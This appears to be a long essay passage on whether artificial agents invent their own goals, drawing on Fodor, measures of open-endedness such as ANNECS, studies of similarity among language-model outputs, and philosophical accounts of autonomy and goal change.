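Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, offers a clearer way to put the disagreement. A learner's *latent hypothesis space* contains everything the learner can represent. Its *explicit hypothesis space* contains only the hypotheses it is considering. Perfors compares the first to every document that an English typewriter could produce with unlimited paper, and the second to the pages someone has typed so far. *The Tempest* is in the latent space even if nobody has typed it, but a poem in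 Russian is not. The difference matters because people can read, edit or burn only the typed documents.

On this account, learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and tests them there, but it never adds to the latent space. If something did add to it by rules we could describe, those rules would define a larger latent space that had contained the addition all along. If no rule could explain the addition, it would be arbitrary, and we wouldn't call that learning. Perfors concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial". Wiggins's treatment of transformational creativity as a search at a higher level has much the same structure.

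The argument counts against the view that a goal can come from nowhere. But a goal or concept can be in the latent space and still depend heavily on experience. A rule for forming animal concepts covers both zebras and giraffes, but a learner has to encounter a zebra before the rule produces the concept ZEBRA.

"Trivial" also seems too strong for many artificial agents. Perfors suggests asking how large a learner's latent space is and how strongly the learner favours some parts of it. These questions are hard to answer about a person but easy to answer about the block-moving arm. None of the arm's processes can produce a goal format with a number for height, so towers aren't latent in it at any level.

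Some systems can carry out every possible computation, so they have no expressive power left to gain. Even a very simple system can do this, such as Rule 110, which consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for updating them. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds can also carry out every possible computation, partly because people can learn such systems and reason about them. If so, a new concept cannot extend what a mind could in principle express. They add that a concept not made of simpler concepts can still have parts, just as a letter stored on a computer consists of bits rather than simpler letters.

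This reply assumes that a concept is just a computation. But a robot arm that can't sense temperature can't aim for the warm block, whatever programs it can run. Adding a thermometer would let it form goals that it couldn't have expressed by combining its earlier sensor readings. Fodor could accept this, because adding a sensor is more like surgery than learning.

### Program libraries

Real minds and machines also have limited time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a concept that takes six. If it first builds two chunks of three symbols and names each one, it can express the six-symbol concept by combining the two names. Learning has expanded what the mind can express within its limits.

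*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that learns in a similar way. It writes programs to solve tasks while "awake" and has two kinds of "sleep" phase. In one, it extracts useful pieces from the programs it has found and adds them to its programming language as new named instructions. In the other, it invents practice programs in the enlarged language and uses them to train a neural network to predict which instructions are likely to solve a new task. The system learned to solve tasks in eight domains. It did not choose its own goals, but an agent could build a library of goals in the same way.

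Suppose an arm has eight blocks and writes its goals with ten symbols: a name for each block, ON and AND. Ignoring brackets, a red-green-blue tower takes seven symbols:

AND(ON(red, green), ON(green, blue)).

After writing several such goals, the arm gives their common structure a name:

TOWER(x, y, z) = AND(ON(x, y), ON(y, z)).

The same goal can now be written as TOWER(red, green, blue), which takes four symbols. Storing the definition takes eight symbols, including its name, and each use saves three, so there is a net saving from the third use onward. The effect on a search through all strings of a given length is much larger.

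| Goal | Symbols before | Symbols after | Strings of that length before | Strings of that length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tower of three blocks | 7 | 4 | 10 million | 14,641 |
| Two towers of three blocks | 15 | 9 | 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁹ |
| Red on green, and white on black | 7 | 7 | 10 million | 19 million |

At a thousand strings a second, trying every string of the right length for the two-tower goal would take about 31,700 years without the name TOWER and 27 days with it. But goals that don't use TOWER become harder to find, as the last row shows, because the language now has eleven symbols. The library also biases the arm towards more of what it has already done.

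This example is consistent with Fodor's claim about expressive power. Anyone can replace TOWER with its definition wherever it appears, so the arm can't express any goal that it couldn't express before. Fodor accepted that practical limits could affect what a mind can express, but he considered them theoretically uninteresting and framed his argument around minds without them. These limits matter a great deal for an agent that has limited time to choose a goal.

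### Three meanings of "a new goal"

Much of the argument about whether agents invent goals mixes up three kinds of change:

- *New content*. The agent becomes able to represent a goal that no combination of its earlier elements could state, as when the arm gets a thermometer.
- *Newly assembled content*. The agent puts together a goal that it could have stated before but never had. IMAGINE's "grow green tree" is an example.
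- *New commitment*. The agent begins to pursue a goal that it could already describe, as when CURIOUS turns from pushing cubes to stacking them.

Fodor's argument is about new content, so it does little to show that assembled goals aren't new. Even if a learner has the concept BACHELOR as soon as she thinks of unmarried men, there was a time before she had thought of them, and experience may have led her to do so.

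Fodor's argument doesn't apply to new commitments, because understanding a goal is different from caring about it. But new commitments raise another puzzle. Someone might start going to the opera because she hopes to come to love it. She already knows what opera is, so she needs no new concept. But she doesn't yet appreciate its value, and that appreciation is what would give her a reason to go.

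The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, puts this as a dilemma. Either a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, in which case she hasn't really changed herself, or they aren't, in which case it's unclear how the change could be her own doing. As with Fodor's learner, whatever she can use to reach the new state seems either to contain it already or to be unconnected to it.

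Callard answers that people can act on *proleptic* reasons, which the publisher's description on Apple Books defines as reasons that a person acknowledges to be defective versions of ones she expects to grasp later. The operagoer might go partly because she enjoys the spectacle, while believing that there is more to opera and trying to hear it. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard holds that such a person keeps working at acquiring the value, rather than deciding once to be changed and then letting the change run its course.

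It's debatable whether this requires a special kind of reason. The operagoer could want to appreciate worthwhile things and trust friends who tell her that opera is one. Her new love of opera would then be continuous with a value she already had, but it would be just as much of a change, since she may end up going for the music alone and no longer care what her friends think.

The autotelic agents have little that corresponds to this. An arm that chooses goals by learning progress may take up stacking and later drop it, but it makes both choices using its designers' criterion, which it never treats as a rough version of a better one. The closest case is the island agent that replaced its own test for juggling, but that agent already understood juggling and was correcting a faulty measurement. Callard's aspirant doesn't yet fully grasp what she is trying to value.

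### What remains of the puzzle

An agent can't adopt a goal that its current representation can't express, and any orderly process that changes the representation also has limits. So nobody can defend the claim that an agent invents goals by saying that the goals were in no way latent in it. But the same is true of every learner, so the puzzle gives no reason to think that artificial agents in particular can't invent goals.

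The puzzle does show that the claim that an agent invents new goals can mean quite different things. Absolute Zero's learner assembles new content, but only within its three kinds of problem. In CURIOUS, only the agent's commitments change. HOLMES is a better example of new content, because it adds goal spaces of its own.

An agent that can already write any program could get new content only from new kinds of input, such as thermometer readings. Anything else it invents must lie in which goals it assembles and which of those it pursues. Both depend on its search, its library and its record of past attempts.

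## Measuring the novelty of goals, and for whom they are new

Whether a goal counts as new depends on what it is compared with and who makes the comparison. Researchers call the person or program that makes it the *observer*. For example, OMNI-EPIC's first moving platform was new compared with the system's three starting tasks, but not compared with everything Python can express.

### New to an observer

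Sigaud and colleagues define a process as open-ended if it will always go on to produce something that an observer considers new. The observer may be a person using their own judgment or an algorithm with a set measure of difference.

Such a process must generate infinitely many different things. Let N(t) be the number of distinct items it has generated by time t. By definition, there is a later time when the total is at least N(t) + 1. Applying the definition k times in succession shows that the total eventually reaches at least N(t) + k. Since k can be as large as we like, the total has no upper limit.

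Nobody can watch an agent forever to check whether it is open-ended, so Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting the new goals over its life and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it levels off.

A short run can mislead. If the block-moving arm draws 10,000 goals at random from its 970,200 arrangements, about 9,950 will be distinct. A graph of the number of distinct goals will therefore look almost straight, although it must eventually flatten.

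### Surprising but learnable

The agent that counts ever higher always has a new goal, but a dull one. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) try to exclude such cases by defining novelty in terms of prediction. Their observer watches a sequence of items, which could be an agent's goals, and learns to predict later ones. The observer's loss, ℓ(t,T), measures how badly it predicts item T after seeing the items up to t, and E denotes an average over chance. They call a system open-ended if it meets two conditions.

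*Novelty* means that, for an observer who stops learning at time t, there is always something harder to predict further ahead. For every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].

*Learnability* means that seeing more of the sequence always helps. For every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

Suppose an agent's first three goals are to stack two blocks, to stack three, and to build an arch, with these average losses:

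- ℓ(1,2) = 1.0
- ℓ(1,3) = 1.4
- ℓ(2,3) = 0.9

An observer who has seen only the first goal finds the arch harder to predict than the taller stack, with a loss of 1.4 compared with 1.0, which fits the novelty condition. Seeing the second goal reduces the loss for the arch from 1.4 to 0.9, which fits learnability. If the loss had risen to 1.5, the second goal would have misled the observer and learnability would have failed. Three goals can't establish novelty, however, because the condition also requires a later goal with a loss above 1.4 for an observer who has seen only the first, then one with a higher loss still, and so on.

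Whether this excludes the counting agent depends on the observer. An observer that has worked out the rule predicts every later goal perfectly, so its loss stays at zero and the novelty condition isn't met. But an observer that always expects the latest goal to be repeated has a loss of T − t, which grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so both conditions hold. The same observer also counts the robot whose target speeds creep towards its maximum as open-ended, because the formulas set no minimum for how much the loss has to rise. The definition is precise once someone has chosen an observer, but a poor choice can make trivial cases count as open-ended.

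Hughes and colleagues test their definition on a television that shows random noise, a familiar trap for agents that seek out surprises. No one can predict the next picture, but the noise always has the same statistics. A model that stops learning at any point therefore predicts all later pictures equally well, so the pictures do not count as novel. Goals from an arm that picks arrangements at random are not novel either, because an observer who knows that all 970,200 arrangements are equally likely needs about 19.9 bits to identify each goal, and that number never rises.

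In a second version, someone keeps switching the television to a new channel with arbitrary statistics. The observer may now find each channel novel, but earlier channels don't help it predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

Hughes and colleagues argue by the same reasoning that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. It may seem open-ended to a person, who can't remember so much. They accept that the argument does not hold when the model's context keeps changing. This exception seems to apply to OMNI-EPIC's growing archive and the island agents' notes.

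### How long novelty lasts

Real observers watch for a limited time, so Hughes and colleagues also define *finite* open-endedness, which is open-endedness up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in XLand2, a successor to XLand. XLand2 has 25 billion possible task variants, and training favours those from which the agent can learn. A person who watches AdA at intervals keeps seeing new abilities, but Hughes and colleagues say the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network.

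So an observer can stop being surprised by an agent long before the agent runs out of tasks. But the observer in this example is judging what AdA can do, and the training process supplies AdA's tasks. The plateau is evidence about how long a large task space can support new skills, but it doesn't show how long an agent could keep inventing its own goals.

Novelty can also end because the observer falls behind. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended for expert players, who are surprised by its moves and can learn from them. An observer who knew perfect play would never be surprised. An average player would eventually stop learning from such a system because its style would be too strange.

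### Counting new challenges

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more practical measure for POET, the system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. POET keeps a population of courses, each paired with an agent that trains on it. It creates new courses by changing old ones, and sometimes moves an agent to another course if it does better there than that course's current agent.

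Their measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if it meets two requirements:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run.
- Some agent eventually solves it.

The first requirement excludes courses that existing agents can handle, and the second excludes impossible ones. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The system described every course with a few numbers and gradually ran out of new courses. Enhanced POET instead sets the height of the ground at each point with a small neural network that can grow more complex. Its count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve, but they still expect the count to flatten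 eventually, because a robot can physically cross only so many courses.

The count depends on the agents as well as the courses. If the agents learn slowly or specialise too narrowly, a course that a better learner would find easy can count as a new challenge. A long series of slightly harder courses can also raise the total without adding anything a person would find interesting.

Faldor and colleagues therefore added a third requirement for OMNI-EPIC, that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with earlier ones. By this measure, OMNI-EPIC did better than a version without the judgements of interestingness. That result partly follows from the design, because only the full system selected tasks for the quality being measured. But the full system also scored higher on a separate measure of variety that used no such judgements, so the difference was probably real.

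### Maps and lists

That separate measure was a form of *coverage*. Researchers measure a robot's coverage by dividing the possible states into cells and counting how many the robot has reached. Faldor and colleagues did this for tasks. They used a neural network to convert each task's description and code into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and then reduced each embedding to two numbers. They laid a grid over the resulting map and counted the occupied cells. The full system kept its lead with grids of different sizes.

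A coverage score depends on what the map records. A map that records only each block's column and row would put "red on green" in the same cell as "green on red". On a very fine grid, an arm could fill thousands of cells by nudging a single block. An open-ended process can also leave parts of its space unexplored. Hughes and colleagues mention simple Go strategies that amateurs can learn and that beat copies of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, so years of surprising play evidently left gaps.

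Fixed lists have a similar weakness because they miss anything that isn't on them. If a checklist of island activities has no entry for juggling, an agent that invents juggling scores nothing for it. The original POET had this problem too, since it compared courses by features its designers had chosen, such as roughness and gap width.

Enhanced POET avoids the list by comparing how courses rank its agents. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground. The system turns their ranks into the numbers 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course with high stumps, C comes first because it walks with one leg raised, followed by A and then B, which gives 0, −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is

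√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.22.

A third course that also ranks the agents A, B, C is at distance zero from flat ground, however different it looks. Novelty is therefore relative to the agents, and a course is new if it ranks them in a new order. On the original type of course, this method produced as much variety as the hand-picked features did, but took about 82% more computation.

### How alike are language models' ideas?

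Many recent goal generators rely on language models, so it matters whether different models tend to produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

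For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They sorted the answers by idea in two ways, by grouping their embeddings and by having a language model label each answer. Pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea.

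Some of the effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

The two papers differ more on what the rest look like. Jiang and colleagues plotted their metaphors on a two-dimensional map and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues made such maps for twelve topics, two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. In a larger set of answers from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river, only 3.3% mentioned weaving, and the rest made many other comparisons. Faldor and colleagues used the same embedding model and reduction method for their map of tasks, so that map may also leave out much of the variation.

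Neither study shows whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Asking models to avoid clichés or write as a startling poet increased the spread of the answers' embeddings. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A goal generator might similarly produce goals whose embeddings are further apart without producing many more distinct ideas.

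Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent human judgements of quality for each example and found that model judges matched people less well where people disagreed with each other. People probably also disagree about what is interestingly new, and a single score from a model can hide that disagreement.

### New to the agent or new to everyone

Boden distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is *psychologically* new if the person who has it has never had it before, and *historically* new if, as far as we know, nobody has. A child who works out for herself that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3 has had a psychologically new idea, though not a historically new one.

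The same distinction applies to goals. IMAGINE's goal "grow green tree" was new to the agent but not to the researchers, who had held it back as a test. Their familiarity with the goal doesn't reduce the agent's part in forming it. If it did, we could make an agent less self-determined just by thinking of its goals first.

Surprise is no better as evidence of self-determination. A designer could write a thousand strange goals in a file and have the agent take one each day. Observers who hadn't seen the file might be surprised every time, even though the designer had chosen every goal. How well an observer can predict an agent depends partly on what the observer knows. A person whose choices are easy to predict can still be making them herself, though predictability matters for other reasons, including safety.

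Psychological novelty seems more relevant because it concerns the agent's own history, but it isn't enough either. When the researchers replaced all the goals in Little-Zoo partway through training, the replacements were new to the agent, but people had written them. Psychological novelty also isn't necessary, because an agent might return to an old goal after learning something that gives it a reason to, and this could owe more to the agent than a random new goal would.

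Psychological novelty can at least be measured in principle. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer, as AlphaGo is when it plays against itself and learns from its own discoveries. An agent could likewise record how well it predicts its own later goals. This record would be harder to interpret for a language model, because its training text already contains a vast number of human goals. The online search that did not find OMNI-EPIC's environments is some evidence that they were historically new, but it can't show what was in the model's training data.

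## Which part of the system sets the goal

A goal can surprise every observer even if the agent had no part in setting it. For example, a designer might write a thousand strange goals in a file for the agent to pursue. To judge how much of a goal comes from the agent, we can check who fixed each part of the goal-setting system. *Authorship* here means the share of a goal's content and adoption that is due to the agent rather than its designer.

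### Who fixed each part

Colas and colleagues sort autotelic systems into three groups by their degree of autonomy. In the lowest group, developers write both the goal descriptions and the goal-achievement functions. Systems in the middle group learn their goal descriptions but use goal-achievement functions written by developers. Those in the top group learn both.

The table below lists two systems from each group, starting with the lowest group. "Both" means the designers wrote a procedure and the agent's experience filled it in.

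| System | Goal descriptions | Support | Sampling rule | Goal-achievement function | Selection criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS | Designer: target positions | Designer: every target in each module | Both: a formula applied to the agent's success record | Designer: closeness to the target | Designer: learning progress |
| Agent57 | Designer: weights on two rewards, and a discount rate | Designer: preset options | Both: choices adapt during training | Designer: the weighted sum of the rewards | Designer: the objective that the selector learns from |
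| RIG | Both: codes learned from images | Both: codes like those of past images | Both: draws from curves fitted to the codes | Designer: distance between codes | Designer: likeness to past images |
| Skew-Fit | Both: codes learned from images | Both: codes like those of past images | Both: draws from a model trained on reweighted images | Designer: distance between codes | Designer: rarity |
| DIAYN | Both: the designer's labels, with learned meanings | Designer: a set number of labels | Designer: every label equally likely | Both: a discriminator trained on the agent's states | Designer: no preference among labels |
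| IMAGINE | Both: the partner's sentences, in a learned encoding | Both: sentences heard, plus word swaps | Designer: half heard, half imagined | Both: a judge trained on the partner's descriptions | Designer: an even split between heard and imagined |

No cell in the table lists the agent alone. The agent's experience contributes more to the goal descriptions and the scoring in the lower rows, but the last column is "Designer" in every row. The other systems in the survey's top group follow the same pattern. Developers chose their sampling strategies, which the survey lists as diversity, intermediate difficulty and empowerment. The survey's list of things an autotelic agent may have to learn includes how to sample goals, but not what the sampling should favour.

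The ranking also leaves out how the agents choose among their goals, and on that measure CURIOUS does more than DIAYN. DIAYN is in the top group because it learns its own reward function, but its experience does not affect which label it draws next. CURIOUS is in the lowest group, yet it keeps adjusting its choice of module in response to its successes and failures. Which of the two does more to set its own goals depends on whether we care more about what the goals mean or about which one the agent pursues.

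An agent could in principle learn its criterion too, but training the criterion would require another standard, which would probably come from the designer.

### Agent57 and the edge of the agent

Agent57, the game-playing system that mixes the game's score with a bonus for exploring, has a module that picks the mixture at the start of each training episode. The system then tries to maximise

R = β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (exploration bonus),

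where the two weights add up to 1. The module also picks how strongly to discount later rewards.

Suppose going left earns 10 points and a bonus of 2, and going right earns 4 points and a bonus of 12. If the points have a weight of 0.8 and the bonus 0.2, left is worth 8.4 and right 5.6, so the system should go left. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, left is worth 4.4 and right 9.6, so it should go right. Colas and colleagues regard the weights as a goal because they determine what counts as doing well.

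Agent57 qualifies as autotelic only because Colas and colleagues treat this module as part of the agent, which Agent57's developers did not. The survey's table also lists XLand as autotelic, which makes sense only if the training process that supplies the players' goals counts as part of the agent.

We could also draw the boundary of the block-moving arm in different places. If the agent is only the neural network that controls the motors, every goal comes from outside it. If the agent includes the sampling rule, it selects its own goals. If we also count the engineer, the system even wrote the goal format. The arm moves the blocks the same way in all three cases. If authorship depended only on what we count as part of the system, we could give the arm more of it just by counting more.

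### Does everything depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem affects agency in general. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

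The computer scientist Nan Jiang gives an example in which an agent's boundary can be drawn in different places. A learning algorithm processes its observations with a neural network. We can count the whole network and the random-number generator as part of the agent, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change some standard quantities, such as the best policy. The source of action can also depend on how we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues have a method for finding agents in a causal model, and its answer depends on which variables the model includes.

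Goals raise the same difficulty. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone can't rule out these descriptions, since any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero everywhere. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what we choose to count as adaptation. A policy that gives a different action in each state looks adaptive if any change of output counts, but fixed if we consider that it always gives the same action in the same state.

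The argument is informal. Abel and colleagues give no precise definition of a frame and no proof, and they say it is unclear which principles should guide the choice of one. Even if they are right, whether an agent selects its goals is a matter of fact once we have said where the agent ends. Similarly, speed depends on a frame of reference, but a car can still be over the speed limit relative to the road.

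Wherever we draw the agent's boundary, the choices of Agent57's selecting module adapt during training, and engineers wrote the two rewards that it mixes. Authorship then concerns what each component depends on, and it matters much less whether we call the component part of the agent. We still have to decide how finely to divide the system. If we treat the arm's sampling rule as a single component, both the designer and the agent contributed to it. Separating the formula from the success record is more useful here because it shows that the designer wrote the formula and the arm's attempts produced the record.

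### Popa: the goals belong to people

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the goals an AI system sets for itself are sub-goals of goals that people built into it. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, and it might overestimate the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. Both behaviours serve the goal the designers chose, which is to get people to seek help.

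Popa contrasts such systems with living things, to which we can attribute goals such as survival and reproduction. She thinks the contrast would hold even for artificial life forms that could reproduce. Their offspring would exist because a research project required them, perhaps because breeding was cheaper than building each generation from scratch. She accepts that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency, but thinks only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue their own goals.

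She is concerned with responsibility. If a toy robot learns to run around the apartment and injures a child, we can trace responsibility to its designers and the institutions that approved it by considering what the robot was for and which safety norms it should have respected. If we consider only what the robot learned, it can seem that nobody is to blame.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a designer's purpose to an agent's sub-goal, because a goal can serve the designer's purpose without being a sub-goal of anything the agent pursues. Suppose a laboratory built the block-moving arm to test a theory of child development. Lining up the blocks serves that purpose, but the arm doesn't line them up to help psychologists. It would have chosen the same arrangement if the laboratory had built it to amuse visitors. The difference is harder to see in the mental health software, because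 the software's purpose and its program's goal are nearly the same.

Popa's conclusion about responsibility may not depend on the stronger claim. Someone who releases a machine that forms its own goals can be responsible for the results because they released it, whoever the goals belong to.

### Totschnig: a final goal can change

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, uses "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense of deciding one's own goal. He argues that a future general AI that broadly understands the world, and itself as part of it, could change its final goal. He claims only that this is possible in principle, and he excludes today's systems, which he thinks have a limited and fixed picture of the world.

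His target is what he calls the *finality argument*:

1. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves the agent's final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. So a rational agent never changes its final goal.

Totschnig objects that this treats the goal as separate from the agent's understanding of the world. He argues first that what a goal means depends on that understanding. Suppose an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used a paper clip, into such objects. Whether those objects still count as paper clips depends on what the AI thinks a paper clip is. More precise wording doesn't solve the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone asked us today to pursue a goal about phlogiston, a substance chemists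 no longer believe in, we would have to decide whether to drop the goal or work out what its author would have wanted. Totschnig concludes that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for all practical purposes, determining the goal itself.

RIG shows why reinterpreting a goal isn't enough for self-determination. When its autoencoder trains further, the same code can come to represent a different scene, so the goal changes even though the numbers stay the same. But there is no reason to say that RIG decided on the new scene. In the phlogiston case, someone has to weigh two readings of the goal and settle on one, and doing so makes the result look like self-determination.

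Totschnig's second point is that a general AI would understand that a goal's validity comes from some value the goal serves. It would therefore adopt only goals that seem valid in light of the values it recognises. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it assumes that the AI's judgements about value affect its goals, which is the very connection his opponents deny. An agent can understand what would justify a goal without being moved by the lack of a justification. A person can know what a religion requires, and why its followers consider it binding, without taking it up. An AI might likewise predict exactly what people would say against filling the universe with paper clips, and still do it. An agent built with that connection between judgements and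 goals could revise its final goal, but the argument doesn't show that every general AI would have it. Segerdahl (2022), who discussed the paper on a research ethics blog, notes that this debate seems to assume that we should project the right human self-image onto future AI, and asks whether that aim makes sense.

Popa writes about current systems and Totschnig about possible ones, so they disagree less than they first seem to. They do disagree about whether a system that starts with a goal people gave it could ever come to have its own goal instead.

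### Ends that lead to other ends

In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) asks how anyone could rationally choose something to pursue for its own sake. His answer uses the idea of a *maieutic end*, an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The name comes from the Greek word for midwifery.

His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She settles on becoming a surgeon. This achieves her earlier end of choosing a career, so she no longer has to pursue that end. She may then pursue surgery for its own sake, even though she chose it because she needed a career.

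If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige, but she would still have a reason if surgery had become a final end for her. Schmidtz compares a person's starting ends to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. Critics reply that the old wish for a career might still be driving her. Schmidtz agrees that this is true of some people, but he thinks it is a fact about their psychology that we would have to discover in each case.

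He is writing about rational choice, but his model also suggests how a criterion supplied by someone else could lead to goals that are the agent's own. If we treat the arm's learning-progress rule as a maieutic end, roughly "find something to practise", the model fits fairly well within a single attempt. While the arm is lining up the blocks, its reward depends only on where the blocks are, not on learning progress.

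The model fits the arm's behavior badly over many attempts, because the arm turns to something else once its success rate at an arrangement stops changing, even if it can now make the arrangement perfectly.

An engineer could fix this by giving each adopted goal a share of practice that it keeps after progress ends. That would make the arm persistent, but Kate can also compare surgery with other things she cares about and give it up if it no longer seems worthwhile. Schmidtz accepts a version of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that people can consider what their final ends should be only if they already care about some things. He adds that these starting points can change over time, partly through the habits people form. An arm with one criterion has nothing else to judge that criterion by. An agent with several concerns, each of which it could revise in light of the others, would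 be closer to Kate, even if its designer had supplied all of them at the start. Whether people's starting concerns are supplied in a similar way is a separate question.

### An adequate range of options

Another defense of agents that only select their goals is that a person can live autonomously without inventing her options. In his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous life requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options.

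Raz illustrates the last condition with a man trapped in a pit who has enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he has no important choices. The options also have to be varied, though the person doesn't have to create them. Raz says that choosing among hundreds of identical houses hardly counts as a choice, compared with choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also study autonomy by looking at its limits, and they note that philosophers have mostly concentrated on how agents are free.

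By Raz's standard, the arm's 970,200 arrangements are a poor range, since most of them differ about as little as the identical houses do. The arm with 35 goals, which include towers and pyramids, may well have a better range. XLand's goals are still more varied, although its players don't choose among them.

But the condition assumes a chooser who can appreciate the variety. Suppose the arm could aim for a tower, a row or a picture of a face, and its success rate was rising equally fast at all three. A sampling rule based on learning progress would give each a probability of one third. It would do the same for three nearly identical rows, because it compares goals only by how fast the arm is improving at them. Adding more varied goals would change what the arm ends up doing, but it wouldn't give the arm any more basis for choosing between them.

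Raz's independence condition doesn't fill this gap. A manipulator interferes with how a person forms her preferences. The arm had no preferences for its designer to interfere with, so the designer didn't manipulate it. Since it had no preferences, there was also nobody for the range of options to serve. The condition therefore applies to artificial agents only in part. It gives a good reason not to require that agents invent their options, and a reason to prefer varied goal spaces to merely large ones. But it can't show that an agent chooses autonomously when a designer also supplied its evaluations, unless the agent can use some of those evaluations to assess others.

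### Changing one part at a time

We can test much of this by changing one component, keeping the others fixed, and seeing which goals change. For example, we could do this with a robot arm that chooses its goals only from arrangements it has already produced and favours those where its success rate is changing.

| Change | Effect on the arm's goals |
|---|---|
| Add height to the goal format | The arm can aim for a tower once it has stacked blocks by accident |
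| Reverse the goal-achievement function | The same six numbers now mean squares to keep the blocks away from |
| Glue the green block to the table from the start | Arrangements with the green block anywhere else never enter the support |
| Replace the arm's record with another arm's | The arm practises what the other arm would have practised |
| Restart the random-number generator from a different seed | The arm picks different arrangements of the same kinds |

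The last two changes both alter which arrangements the arm picks, but only one involves anything the arm has learned. To test whether the arm's choices depend on what it has learned, we can keep the seed the same and change the result of one attempt, for instance by nudging a block into place so that a failure becomes a success. An arm that draws uniformly from all 970,200 arrangements will still pick the same goals, while one that follows learning progress may pick different ones because its record has changed.

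A percentage of authorship calculated from such results would depend on which alternatives we tried. Suppose the arm is choosing between a row and a corner arrangement. In record 1, its success rate has risen by 0.3 at the row and fallen by 0.1 at the corners. In record 2, its success rate has fallen by 0.1 at the row and risen by 0.3 at the corners. The table gives the share of practice that goes to the row.

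| Criterion | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in success | 75% | 25% |
| Rising success only | 100% | 0% |
| Falling success only | 0% | 100% |

If the arm starts with record 1 and counts any change, swapping the record moves the row's share by 50 percentage points, while switching to rising success moves it by 25. The agent's history then seems to matter twice as much as the designer's formula. If the arm starts by counting only rising success, swapping the record and switching to falling success each move the share by 100 points, so the two seem to matter equally. Because the result depends on the starting point, it is safer to report what each part does than to add the parts up.

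Two further tests look beyond the arm's next choice. The first varies the arm's experience as much as possible to see which components change. Its record and support will change, but its goal format and criterion will not. The second test follows from Schmidtz's model. We let the arm settle into practising the row, switch off the criterion that led it there, and see whether it still favours the row. The arm's preference disappears at the next draw, whereas Kate would still be a surgeon after the equivalent change.

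Cloos and colleagues ran similar tests on their island agents, but they assigned the goals themselves after editing the agents' notes. A more direct test would be to swap the notes of Agent 12, which made pictures on the ground, with those of an agent that had climbed the Spire, and then give neither agent a task. If each took up the other's projects, the notes would account for much of the agents' choice of goals.

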